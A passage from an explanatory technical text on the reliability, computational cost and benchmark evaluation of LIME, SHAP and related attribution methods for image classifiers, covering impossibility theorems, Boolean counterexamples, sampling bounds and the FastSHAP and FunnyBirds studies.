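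The theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. Linearity here means that if the model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP with the marginal value function have both properties (under mild smoothness conditions for integrated gradients). LIME is not complete, so the theorem does not apply to it. There are two assumptions:

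- The feature can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline includes values more than δ away.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to include models that behave as hypothesised near the input and follow straight lines elsewhere. Large enough ReLU networks, a common type of neural network built from piecewise linear functions, meet this condition.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that under these assumptions

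specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity,

so no way of reading the scores can guarantee a better result than guessing.

The proof works by changing the model far from the input. Suppose a pixel has brightness 0.5, the baseline is black (0), and the user wants to know what happens between 0.4 and 0.6. The pixel's score is the output at 0.5 minus the output at 0. The output changes linearly between the values in the table.

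| Behaviour near 0.5 | Output at 0 | At 0.4 | At 0.5 | At 0.6 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Falling | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Rising | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Falling | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 |

Raising or lowering the output at 0 can produce any score without changing the outputs between 0.4 and 0.6. The last two rows also show that a pixel with a score of zero can still affect the output. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a clinical-trials study that inferred from Shapley values near zero that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on survival.

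With more pixels, the proof uses a model that is a sum of one-pixel functions, and linearity keeps their scores separate. These models have no interactions, so the failure has a different cause from the loss of joint effects in the previous section. The failure is consistent with Bordt and von Luxburg's result that Shapley values recover the functions of an additive model, because recovering a function takes scores for many inputs. One explanation gives only a single point on the function, measured from the function's average.

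### How much does the worst case matter?

The theorem concerns the worst case over a rich class of models. It does not show whether trained networks behave like the models in the table, or how often scores mislead people in practice. For a linear model, the scores identify each feature's effect.

Bilodeau and colleagues also calculate how often the attribution score and the slope have opposite signs in a simple family of models, f(x) = axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. With n = 2 and a baseline whose values average 0 and whose squares average 0.6, the score at x = 1 is 0.4a − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1. Their signs disagree when a is between 0.5 and 2.5, which happens about 30% of the time. For other baselines in the range they consider, the rate is between 25% and 50%. These rates depend on the chosen family of models, so they can't be applied to image classifiers.

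A dishonest developer could also create the worst case. Kumar and colleagues describe work by Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminate illegally on realistic inputs but behave differently on the unfamiliar ones that KernelSHAP generates. KernelSHAP's explanations made the models look fair. As in the proof, the models' behaviour far from the data determined the scores.

For very small changes, the gradient at the input is a better guide. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that if the gradient exists and the change is small enough, the gradient can always distinguish a sensitive output from an insensitive one. SHAP has no such guarantee, however small the change, because its scores still depend on the distant baseline.

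### Tests with single pixels

To see whether real networks avoid the worst case, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets (MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing). They explained each network's outputs for 20 test examples. For images, they treated every pixel as a feature and tested a sample of ten pixels. The image networks averaged 99% accuracy on MNIST, 90% on Fashion-MNIST and 80% on CIFAR-10.

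The correct answers came from making 20 copies of each example and changing only one feature, by up to 10% of its range in either direction. The first task, called recourse, was to predict whether raising or lowering the feature would give a higher output. The second was to predict whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature, which matters for detecting reliance on a spurious cue such as a watermark.

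SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost every experiment. On some tabular tasks, LIME, plain gradients and SmoothGrad did much better. On the image datasets, all the methods performed about as well as guessing.

The image results are weak evidence about ordinary LIME and SHAP explanations, because users usually look at regions rather than single pixels. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and changing one of them slightly may have almost no effect on the output. Bilodeau and colleagues report that very small changes sometimes did not alter the computed output at all. Even plain gradients did poorly, so the task itself was hard.

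The LIME version in these tests adds random noise to every pixel instead of hiding superpixels. It then fits a penalised linear model to 100 noisy copies, so for MNIST it has to estimate 784 coefficients from 100 samples. For SHAP, Bilodeau and colleagues used the shap package's image masker, which hides groups of pixels together, so a pixel's score may partly reflect its neighbours.

The theorem does not directly cover the effect of hiding a region either, because a mask entry can only be 0 or 1 and has no nearby values. It is relevant to changes that masks do not make. For example, if LIME or SHAP compares bright snow with a black patch and gives the snow a positive score, the user still does not know whether slightly darker snow would raise or lower the output for "wolf".

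### Running the classifier on the changed picture

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model on inputs that answer it. To find out whether a group of pixels can raise the output, for example, a user can change them at random many times and check for a rise. If the output can never rise, this test never gives a false alarm. If it can, the chance of detecting this in n runs is, according to their theorem,

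1 − [ 1 − (2ε / (Lδ))ᵖ ]ⁿ,

where p is the number of pixels, δ is the largest change to each pixel and ε is the smallest rise that matters. L, the Lipschitz constant, limits how fast the output can change.

Bilodeau and colleagues give the example of a possible watermark covering ten pixels. They set L to 1 and look for a 1% rise in the output when the pixels change by up to 5%. Each random change then has about a 1 in 10,000 chance (0.4¹⁰) of detecting the response. They give a total of roughly 20,000 runs for a 90% chance of success. The table shows how the formula's result depends on the number of pixels.

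| Pixels changed together | Runs for a 90% chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5 |
| 5 | 224 |
| 10 | 22,000 |
| 20 | 209 million |

They also prove that no other way of choosing the inputs avoids this exponential growth in the worst case, if the user knows nothing more about the model.

The figure for ten pixels is optimistic because the formula assumes that the strongest response lies well inside the tested range. If the output rises only when all ten pixels are close to their maximum change, a random change is 2¹⁰ times less likely to detect it, and the test needs about 22 million runs. Doubling L has the same effect, and users rarely know L for a real network.

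Testing a specific change takes far fewer runs than searching for an unknown response. Someone who wants to know how darker snow affects a wolf classifier can make 20 copies of the photograph with the snow at different brightness levels and run the classifier on each. A default LIME explanation takes 1,000 runs, and the results of this test need no surrogate or averaging. However, the edited pictures must look natural enough for the classifier's outputs to be meaningful, and the results cover only the change tested.

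If the user does not already suspect the snow, a LIME or SHAP explanation may highlight it. Another option is to search automatically for the most influential change. Bilodeau and colleagues mention a method by Fong and Vedaldi that learns which areas to blur to change a class probability, but they note that researchers have not yet established mathematically when such methods are reliable.

### Can an irrelevant region get the highest score?

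*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) uses logic to define which features matter to a prediction. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at their current values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. It is minimal if removing any feature would end that guarantee. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise.

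*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) gives a Boolean function (its inputs and output are all 0 or 1) in which an irrelevant feature has the largest Shapley value. In terms of pictures, suppose a detector outputs 1 if a branch and exactly two of three birds are visible. The original picture shows the branch and all three birds, so the output is 0.

If the three birds stay visible, the output is 0 whether or not the branch is hidden, so the birds form a sufficient set. Every sufficient set must include all three birds, because hiding one bird in the original picture changes the output to 1. The birds are therefore relevant and the branch is irrelevant.

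Huang and Marques-Silva calculate the Shapley values from v(S), the average output when the regions in S are visible and every other region is equally likely to be visible or hidden. The table gives this average with and without the branch in S.

| Birds known to be visible | Branch unknown | Branch known to be visible | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3/16 | 3/8 | 3/16 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
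| 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The branch is equally likely to come first, second, third or last, so its Shapley value is the average of the four changes, 11/64 or about 0.17. The four scores must sum to the actual output minus the average output, 0 − 3/16, which leaves about −0.12 for each bird. The irrelevant branch therefore has the largest absolute score.

The result holds without averaging over the unknown regions. The next table also includes Shapley values for a fixed baseline and LIME scores with equally weighted masks.

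| Region | Output if hidden in the original | Shapley, averaged | Shapley, fixed baseline | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each bird | 1 | −0.12 | −0.08 | 0.125 |
| Branch | 0 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.375 |

All three methods rank the branch first. LIME also gives each bird a positive score, although hiding a bird raises the output.

Huang and Marques-Silva prove that similar functions exist for every number of features from four up. To see how common such problems are, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, checked every input of all 65,534 non-constant Boolean functions with four features. The last column shows the cases they found as a share of the 1,048,544 combinations of function and input.

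| Problem | Functions affected | Cases per combination |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a non-zero score | 99.67% | 74.6% |
| An irrelevant feature outscores a relevant one | 61.72% | 10.0% |
| A relevant feature scores zero | 11.90% | 4.1% |
| An irrelevant feature has the largest score | 1.90% | 0.16% |

The percentages of functions look alarming partly because a function counts as affected if it has even one bad input. The most serious problem occurs in fewer than two combinations per thousand. The survey also weights every possible function equally, whereas training favours functions that fit patterns in data. We therefore can't apply any of these rates to image classifiers.

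### Is this a fault or a different question?

Huang and Marques-Silva object that Shapley values violate a property stated in earlier work by Štrumbelj and Kononenko, that a feature with no influence on the prediction receives a contribution of 0. But the dummy axiom guarantees a zero only for a feature that never changes the value function. The branch changes it, because once one bird is hidden, the output depends on whether the branch is visible. Its score of 0.17 correctly describes how much knowing that the branch is visible raises the expected output, averaged over all orders in which the features can be revealed. The score is misleading only if someone takes it to mean that the branch helped determine the prediction of 0.

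Marques-Silva and Huang reject the reply that a positive score marks a feature that pushes the output towards 1, because an irrelevant feature is never needed to change a prediction either. Hiding the branch can never turn the output into 1, but hiding a bird can do so only if the branch stays visible. The definition of relevance does not count this dependence.

*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) answers two more objections. The first is that an explanation should be the sufficient set with the fewest features, not just any minimal one. That requirement would make no difference to most of the published examples, including the birds, because they have only one minimal set. The second objection concerns the definition of Shapley values, and the reply is that the examples use a well-established one.

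The 2023 papers called Shapley values for explainability fundamentally flawed. Later in the same line of research, *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) attributed the problems to the value function, and *The Explanation Game* (2025) attributed them solely to the choice of that function. On this account, the Shapley formula is sound, but SHAP applies it to the wrong quantity.

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, illustrate the problem with a smaller model.

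| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

For the input (1, 1), feature 1 alone guarantees an output of 1, so changing feature 2 has no effect. But feature 1 has a Shapley value of 0, and feature 2 has 0.25. Revealing feature 1 first raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1, while revealing it second lowers the expected output from 1.25 to 1, so the two changes cancel out.

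The corrected scores replace the average output with a logical test. In the simplest version, v(S) is 1 if the features in S are sufficient for the prediction and 0 otherwise. Feature 1 then scores 1 and feature 2 scores 0. In the picture of the birds, each bird scores 1/3 and the branch scores 0. A feature's corrected score is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant.

This correction is hard to apply to photographs. A set of pixels is sufficient only if no change to the rest of the picture could change the label. Small, carefully chosen changes can often alter a network's prediction, so a sufficient set may need to include nearly every pixel, and the scores would then barely distinguish between pixels. Testing only masks with a fixed baseline weakens the requirement, but the result then depends on the baseline again.

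Computation is another obstacle. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* concludes that the new value functions are at least as hard to compute as the old one, although it also proposes simple changes to the SHAP software that achieve some of the desired properties. Huang and Marques-Silva had pointed out that for one class of logic circuits, exact Shapley values are quick to compute but deciding which features are relevant is NP-complete. A fast algorithm for scores that are zero exactly when a feature is irrelevant would also decide relevance, so no such algorithm can work for all of these circuits unless P = NP. In 2023 they proposed listing all the minimal sufficient sets and ranking features by how often they appear, with more weight for smaller sets, but the number of sets can grow exponentially with the number of features.

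Even exact corrected scores would not predict how a classifier responds when someone covers one region. For the "both", "either" and "exactly one" detectors in the previous section, each region has a corrected score of 1/2, but covering one region leaves only the "either" detector's output unchanged.

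## How hard are Shapley values to compute for an image?

An exact Shapley value averages a region's effect over every combination of the other regions. A program that doesn't use the classifier's internal structure has to run the classifier on every mask, because every mask's output has a non-zero weight in the formula. Each additional region doubles the number of masks. The table assumes a classifier that processes 1,000 images a second.

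| Regions | Masks | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 1 second |
| 20 | 1 million | 17 minutes |
| 30 | 1.1 billion | 12 days |
| 50 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 36,000 years |
| 196 | 10⁵⁹ | 3 × 10⁴⁸ years |

Single pixels are far beyond this. A 224 × 224 picture has 50,176 pixels, and its number of masks has more than 15,000 digits.

Knowing the classifier's internal structure can make Shapley values faster to compute. In a linear classifier, revealing a region changes the output by the same amount regardless of which other regions are visible, so 51 runs give all 50 scores exactly. Researchers have therefore asked which other classifiers allow faster computation.

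### Why exact values are hard even for simple classifiers

Complexity theorists call a problem tractable if an algorithm can solve it in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Some problems have solutions that are easy to check but seem hard to find, such as splitting a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal totals. The class NP contains questions about whether such a solution exists, and #P ("sharp P") contains questions about how many there are. Counting solutions is at least as hard as deciding whether there are any. A problem is #P-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in #P.

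A fast way to compute Shapley values would also give a fast way to count the masks that a detector accepts. Suppose an image has d regions, the detector outputs 0 or 1, and the value function averages this output over the unknown regions, each equally likely to be shown or hidden. By completeness, the Shapley values then sum to the detector's output on the full image minus its average output over all masks. Subtracting the sum from the output on the full image gives this average, and multiplying the average by 2ᵈ gives the number of accepted masks.

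Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2021), in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, proved that the link also works in the other direction. If the features are independent, computing SHAP scores is exactly as hard as computing the model's average output. Both are tractable for linear regression, decision trees and ensembles that add up the outputs of many trees, but #P-hard for logistic regression, which passes a weighted sum of the features through an S-shaped function, and for sigmoid networks, which are built from such units. The S-shaped function is what makes logistic regression hard. The weighted sum is linear, so explaining this raw score instead of the probability is easy. This doesn't help with a deep network, whose raw scores are not linear either.

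Van den Broeck and colleagues also studied the conditional value function on an empirical distribution, where the only possible inputs are the rows of a dataset. Computing Shapley values in this setting is #P-hard even for a model that just outputs one of its features. Since this model is so simple, the difficulty comes from the correlations between features.

*On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2021) identifies a broad class of yes-or-no classifiers for which Shapley values can be computed efficiently, again with independent features. These classifiers are logic circuits in which the alternatives joined by "or" can never be true together and the conditions joined by "and" share no features, so probabilities can be added at each "or" and multiplied at each "and". Binary decision trees are a special case.

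Arenas and colleagues also asked whether approximate scores are easier to compute. They considered detectors that have a list of groups of regions and output 1 if every region in at least one group is visible. Under widely believed assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm can reliably estimate the scores to within any chosen percentage, even if no group has more than two regions. If groups can be any size, no such algorithm can even reliably tell which of two regions has the higher score, although a wrong ranking matters little when the two scores are almost equal.

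### Does a fixed baseline make the problem easier?

Image explanations usually fill hidden regions with a fixed baseline, which the hardness results above do not cover. With a fixed baseline, the Shapley values sum to the difference between the model's outputs for the original and baseline images. This difference takes only two model runs to compute, and it cannot be used to work out the average output over all masks.

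*On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) covers fixed baselines and compares them with the marginal and conditional value functions. In the table, "hard" means that no polynomial-time algorithm exists unless widely believed conjectures, such as P ≠ NP, are false.

| Model | Fixed baseline | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, decision trees, sums of trees | tractable | tractable | tractable for independent features, hard for empirical distributions |
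| Tree ensembles that vote on a class | hard | hard | hard |
| Sigmoid neural networks | hard | hard | hard |

A fixed baseline therefore helps with some simple models but not with neural networks in general. The proof for sigmoid networks uses a weighted vote. Suppose three regions have 4, 4 and 1 votes, and a detector outputs 1 if the visible regions have at least 8 votes in total. The region with one vote never changes the output, so the Shapley values are 1/2, 1/2 and 0. If the votes are 4, 3 and 1 instead, the detector outputs 1 only when all three regions are visible, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3. The region with one vote changes the output only if some combination of the other regions has exactly 7 votes. With many regions and large numbers of votes, finding out whether such a combination exists is a hard problem.

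Marzouk and colleagues show that a single sigmoid unit can approximate such a vote closely enough for its Shapley values to reveal which regions never matter. An image network could contain such a unit, so no fast exact algorithm can work for every image network unless P = NP. But this worst-case result depends on extremely small scores. With 50 regions, the proof requires distinguishing scores above about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ from scores below it, a difference too small to matter to someone using a heat map.

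Restricting a network's design can make exact Shapley values tractable. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (Marzouk, Bassan and Katz, 2025) analyses binarized networks, whose weights and internal signals are all +1 or −1, using the marginal value function. Exact Shapley values for these networks can be computed in polynomial time if the width is bounded, but remain hard to compute in general even if the depth is constant. Ordinary image networks are wide and not binarized, so this result gives no practical algorithm for them.

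### Why sampling works anyway

People compute SHAP explanations every day, which may seem to contradict these results. But the results concern exact values or small percentage errors, and estimating a score to within a fixed margin is much easier. A program can reveal the regions in many random orders, record how much the output changes when a given region appears, and average the changes. If the output lies between 0 and 1, each change lies between −1 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, then gives

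chance of an error of ε or more ≤ 2 exp(−mε²/2),

where m is the number of orders. For an error below 0.05 with 95% confidence, m has to be 2 × ln(40) / 0.05², or about 2,950.

With 50 regions, each order takes about 50 runs and gives one measurement for every region, so scoring all the regions takes about 150,000 runs. At 1,000 images a second, that is two and a half minutes instead of 36,000 years. The 95% confidence applies to each region separately. Being 95% confident that all 50 scores are within the margin takes roughly twice as many runs, about 300,000.

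However, a margin of 0.05 is often larger than the scores themselves. If none of the 50 scores is negative, they add up to at most 1, so their average is at most 0.02 and no more than 20 of them can reach 0.05. The next table shows how much computation smaller margins require. Its last column assumes that the changes for a region have a standard deviation of 0.1, which requires much less computation than the worst case.

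| Margin of error | Orders, worst case | Runs, worst case | Runs, standard deviation 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2,950 | 150,000 | 800 |
| 0.01 | 74,000 | 3.7 million | 19,000 |
| 0.002 | 1.8 million | 92 million | 480,000 |

Estimating a score of 0.02 to within 10% takes the number of runs in the bottom row. A score ten times smaller would take a hundred times as many runs for the same percentage error. Because true scores can be as small as those in the voting proof, no practical number of runs guarantees a small percentage error for every classifier.

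A default LIME explanation takes only 1,000 runs, but it estimates a different quantity from the Shapley value. If the masks are weighted equally and the outputs lie between 0 and 1, 1,000 masks bring each coefficient to within about 0.06 of the value it converges to, in the worst case. For a shape that covers five regions, the coefficient converges to 0.06 per region, while the Shapley value is 0.2.

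### Getting more from each run

Using each sampled order together with its reverse can greatly reduce the sampling error. If region B comes before region A in one order, it comes after A in the reversed order. Averaging the two measurements for A counts half of the interaction between A and B, which is the share that the Shapley value assigns to A. If the classifier has no interactions among more than two regions, a single order and its reverse give all the Shapley values exactly. For 50 regions, this takes 100 runs of the classifier. Interactions among three or more regions still cause errors.

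KernelSHAP computes its scores by regression, so each mask can inform every region's score. In practice it samples masks instead of running all of them. *Shapley Values* (2025) shows that the sampled version is exact for an additive value function once the masks are varied enough to determine all the coefficients, which takes at least 49 masks for 50 regions. For other value functions, the error falls as the sample grows.

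*Adalina* (2026) gives an upper limit on the number of runs for an unbiased version of KernelSHAP. The number is of the order of

d log d / ε²,

where ε is the error of all the scores together (the square root of the sum of their squared errors). With 50 regions, outputs of at most 1 and ε = 0.05, the full formula gives a few million runs for 95% confidence. This is a strict target, equivalent to a typical error of only 0.007 per region. A typical error of 0.05 per region would take some tens of thousands. The requirement also grows slowly with the number of regions. Going from 50 regions to 196 multiplies it by about five, whereas the number of masks grows by a factor of 10⁴⁴.

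Covert, Kim and Lee (2022) found in *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* that KernelSHAP needed more than 100,000 samples to converge for a vision transformer with 196 patches.

Leverage SHAP (2025) changes which masks KernelSHAP draws. With 50 regions, ordinary KernelSHAP shows exactly one region in 11% of masks and exactly 25 regions in 0.9%. Leverage SHAP makes every number of visible regions from 1 to 49 equally likely, at 2% each, then reweights the regression to correct for the different sampling (*RelShap*, 2026). *PolySHAP* (2026) reports that this improves the estimates and comes with theoretical guarantees. *Adalina*'s limits for the two sampling schemes grow at the same rate, so the improvement may be only a constant factor.

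*PolySHAP* also adds interaction terms to the regression, so the interactions they capture no longer act as noise in the individual scores. But the number of masks needed for the guarantee grows with the number of terms. For 50 regions, including every pair raises the number of terms from 50 to 1,275.

### Scoring regions in a hierarchy

The shap package's default method for images needs fewer runs because it computes Owen values, which average only over orders that keep each group of regions together. For 64 regions in a balanced hierarchy of halves, exact Owen values take 2,732 runs, compared with 2⁶⁴ for exact Shapley values. But scoring every pixel of a 256 × 256 picture would still take almost 3 billion runs. The package therefore stops at a chosen limit and often assigns credit to whole groups, which SHAP's *Partition explainer* describes as reasonable for adjacent parts of an image.

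Owen values can differ from Shapley values even when the model can be run any number of times. Suppose a cat detector outputs 1 when the face and at least one of the tail and the paw are visible. The face is in the top left quarter of the picture, the tail in the top right and the paw in the bottom left.

| Part | Shapley value | Owen value, top and bottom halves | Owen value, left and right halves |
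|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 2/3 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Tail | 1/6 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Paw | 1/6 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Background | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The tail and the paw have identical roles, but only the one in the same half as the face gets any credit. The package makes its first cut across the longer side, so cropping the picture from portrait to landscape could swap their scores even if the classifier's outputs stayed the same. More runs would not correct this, because they bring the scores closer to the exact Owen values rather than the Shapley values.

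This happens because Owen values always give a group the credit it would have had as a single unit, according to SHAP's source code. When the image is split into top and bottom halves, the top half scores 1, because it is enough for recognition by itself and the bottom half is not. The ordinary Shapley values of the face and the tail add up to only 5/6. *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (2026) describes this treatment of groups as replacing the symmetry and dummy axioms with versions that apply to groups.

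The result therefore depends on whether the groups make sense. According to *O-Shap*, the package's straight cuts and a common superpixel algorithm often fail to follow the meaningful parts of a picture. Its own method groups related regions, such as an object and its background. Rashid and colleagues replace the straight cuts with binary partition trees, which group regions by the image's content. The example in the documentation for ShapBPT, their software, uses 1,000 runs. Such groups can follow an object's outline better, but they are based on the picture, and the classifier may combine regions differently.

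### DeepSHAP

DeepSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced alongside KernelSHAP, uses the network's internal structure instead of running the network on many masked images. It works backwards from the output and divides each unit's change from the baseline among the unit's inputs. In general, the result matches the Shapley values only if the features are independent and the network is linear.

A single ReLU unit, which replaces negative totals with zero, can make DeepSHAP's values wrong, and a deep network has many such units. Suppose the unit's total is 2A + B − 1, where A and B are 1 if a region is visible and 0 if it is hidden. Its output is 0 for the baseline, 1 with A alone, 0 with B alone and 2 with both. The Shapley values are 1.5 for A and 0.5 for B. DeepSHAP divides the total change of 2 in proportion to the weights, giving 1.33 for A and 0.67 for B. Both pairs add up to 2, so checking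 completeness would not reveal the error.

### Training a network to produce the scores

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, train a second network, the explainer, to output all the scores for a picture in one run. They don't need to know any true Shapley values for this. For random pictures, classes and masks, training reduces the squared error

( v(S) − v(nothing) − Σφᵢ )²,

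where the sum runs over the visible regions and φᵢ is the explainer's score for region i. The masks follow KernelSHAP's weights. With enough data, a flexible enough explainer and scores that satisfy completeness, the best possible explainer gives exact Shapley values.

Jethani and colleagues could compare the estimates with nearly exact values on three tabular datasets with 12 to 96 features. KernelSHAP needed 1,200 to 2,000 model runs to match FastSHAP's accuracy. Pairing each mask with its opposite reduced this to 250 to 1,000 runs, and sampling feature orders together with their reversals took 200 to 500.

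For images, they divided each picture into 196 squares and explained the predictions of a ResNet-50 network. The table gives their results for Imagenette, a set of photographs from ten ImageNet classes. Exclusion is the average share of pictures that keep their original label as the highest-scoring squares are removed (lower is better). Inclusion is the average share that keep it when only those squares are shown (higher is better).

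| Method | Minutes for 1,000 pictures | Minutes of training | Exclusion | Inclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, hidden squares set to zero | 1,089.50 | none | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| KernelSHAP, classifier trained on masked pictures | 586.12 | 73.22 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| DeepSHAP | 6.01 | none | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| FastSHAP | 0.04 | 146.49 | 0.51 | 0.79 |

KernelSHAP took about 65 seconds per picture at the package's default settings, so training FastSHAP saved time only when explaining more than about 135 pictures. On CIFAR-10, where training took longer, the break-even point was about 1,500 pictures.

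Computing the true Shapley values for these pictures was infeasible, so the last two columns do not measure the error in the estimates. FastSHAP and the second version of KernelSHAP use the same value function, so they would have the same scores if both were exact. FastSHAP did better on exclusion and worse on inclusion, so at least one of them must have been inaccurate. Jethani and colleagues did not force FastSHAP's image scores to satisfy completeness.

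By default, FastSHAP changes what the scores mean. It calculates v(S) with a second classifier, trained to reproduce the original classifier's predictions from masked pictures. This avoids many problems with unfamiliar inputs, but an ideal second classifier would compute the conditional value function, so a wolf can again get credit when the original classifier uses only the snow. Users can instead train FastSHAP with a fixed baseline. It kept its speed advantage with a fixed baseline in tests on a marketing dataset.

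Covert and colleagues adapted the approach to vision transformers and called it ViT Shapley. They drop the hidden patches' tokens and fine-tune the classifier on masked pictures, so the scores again approximate conditional Shapley values. ViT Shapley was about as accurate as KernelSHAP with 120,000 runs per picture. Training the explainer took about 19 hours for Imagenette and 60 hours for MURA, a set of bone and joint X-rays.

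Covert and colleagues also proved a limit on the explainer's average error:

average error ≤ √( 2H(L − L*) ),

where L is the explainer's average loss, L* is the loss that exact Shapley values would have, and H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/195, or about 5.85 for 196 patches. If L exceeded L* by 0.0001, the average error over all the patches together would be at most 0.034. But L* is unknown. It isn't zero, because even exact Shapley values cannot reproduce the outputs of a classifier with interactions. Covert and colleagues therefore recommend the loss for comparing explainers, not for measuring their error.

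The limit also applies only to the average over pictures like those in the training data. The error for one unusual picture could be much larger, and running the explainer again would not reveal it because the scores would be the same. A user who estimates Shapley values from random orders or masks can repeat the estimate and see how much it varies. For an important picture, such as a scan the classifier got wrong, a user can check the explainer's scores against a long KernelSHAP run with the same value function.

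## How do LIME and SHAP perform in tests with known answers and with people?

An explanation can look convincing and still be wrong about the classifier. A map that outlines a wolf will satisfy most viewers even if the classifier relies on snow. Researchers have no correct map of an ordinary photograph to check an explanation against, because the network may have learned shortcuts that nobody expects. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) therefore calls the true explanation of a real image "fundamentally ill-defined". Removing the top-scoring regions can't establish whether a map is correct either, because Jain and colleagues found that covering patches can disturb a network whichever patches are chosen.

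Researchers use three kinds of test to get around this problem:

- They build images in which they know what decides the class.
- They compare explanations with regions that people have marked.
- They give people explanations and a task, such as predicting the classifier's output.

Even for an artificial image, the "known answer" can mean either the features that determine the label or the features that influence the trained model. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) draw this distinction in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*. If a bird species has both a unique beak and a unique tail, a network may learn only the beak, and a map that ignores the tail is then correct. *XAI-Units* (2025) warns that answers derived from how synthetic data were made may not fit an imperfectly trained model.

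Benchmark designers try to narrow this gap by making the rest of the image useless to the network. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* places circles, squares and triangles on crowded pictures from *Where's Waldo?*, with different backgrounds for training and testing. In *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) use networks that answer questions about artificial scenes, so each question indicates which objects matter. They compare ten explanation methods, and some of their results contradict earlier comparisons.

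### Birds with removable parts

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) uses 50,500 generated pictures of 50 invented bird species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. The software can draw the same bird without its beak and show the background in its place. The training images also include birds with missing parts, so the edited pictures resemble ones the network was trained on, and the test avoids most of the problems with baselines. A part's true importance is how much the network's output falls when the software removes that part.

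Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of networks and explanation methods, including LIME but not SHAP. One score, where 1 is perfect, measures whether a map highlights the parts that matter and leaves out those that don't. It combines several checks, such as whether the prediction stays the same when only the highlighted parts remain. The paper calls this score completeness, but it doesn't measure whether attributions add up to the change in output. The table compares LIME with integrated gradients, Grad-CAM (which uses gradients at a late layer of the network) and RISE (which also uses random masks).

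| Network | LIME | Integrated gradients | Grad-CAM | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.78 |

LIME did well on all three networks without access to their gradients. This was partly because Hesse and colleagues set the threshold for counting a part as highlighted to the value that best balanced the checks.

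LIME also has two scores of zero in the published results, which lower its overall average to about 0.3. The zeros do not mean that LIME failed, because Hesse and colleagues used its output as a yes-or-no map, and the tests of relative importance and of differences between classes are not defined for such a map. LIME's regression gives every region a coefficient, but the researchers did not examine the coefficients in this experiment.

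Other methods did not measure relative importance well. The test ranks the five parts by attribution and by true importance, and a score of 0.5 means the two rankings are unrelated. Integrated gradients scored between 0.59 and 0.67, which corresponds to an average rank correlation of only 0.18 to 0.34. The best score in the study was 0.79. Hesse and colleagues suggest that the methods find the important areas but do not reliably show how much each one matters, or that a single map is too simple to describe the network.

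The benchmark's choice of true answer would also penalise SHAP when parts can replace each other. If either the beak or the tail is enough to recognise a species, the benchmark gives both an importance of zero, while their Shapley values are 1/2 each, as with the "either" detector. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their measure assumes a simplified model that processes each part separately.

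### The same birds as silhouettes

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues built a successor to this benchmark and included KernelSHAP among the methods they tested. They turned the birds into white silhouettes on a black background, which left 47 distinguishable species, and trained a ResNet-50 to recognise them. The table shows three average scores for each method. "Match" measures the overlap between a map and the true importance of the parts, where 1 is perfect. "Bird against background" measures how well the map separates relevant pixels from randomly chosen ones, where 0.5 is chance. "Divergence" measures how much the map differs from the true importance, and lower is better.

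| Method | Match | Bird against background | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.29 | 0.93 | 1.2 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.34 | 0.85 | 1.6 |
| RISE | 0.34 | 0.57 | 1.9 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.38 | 0.51 | 1.9 |

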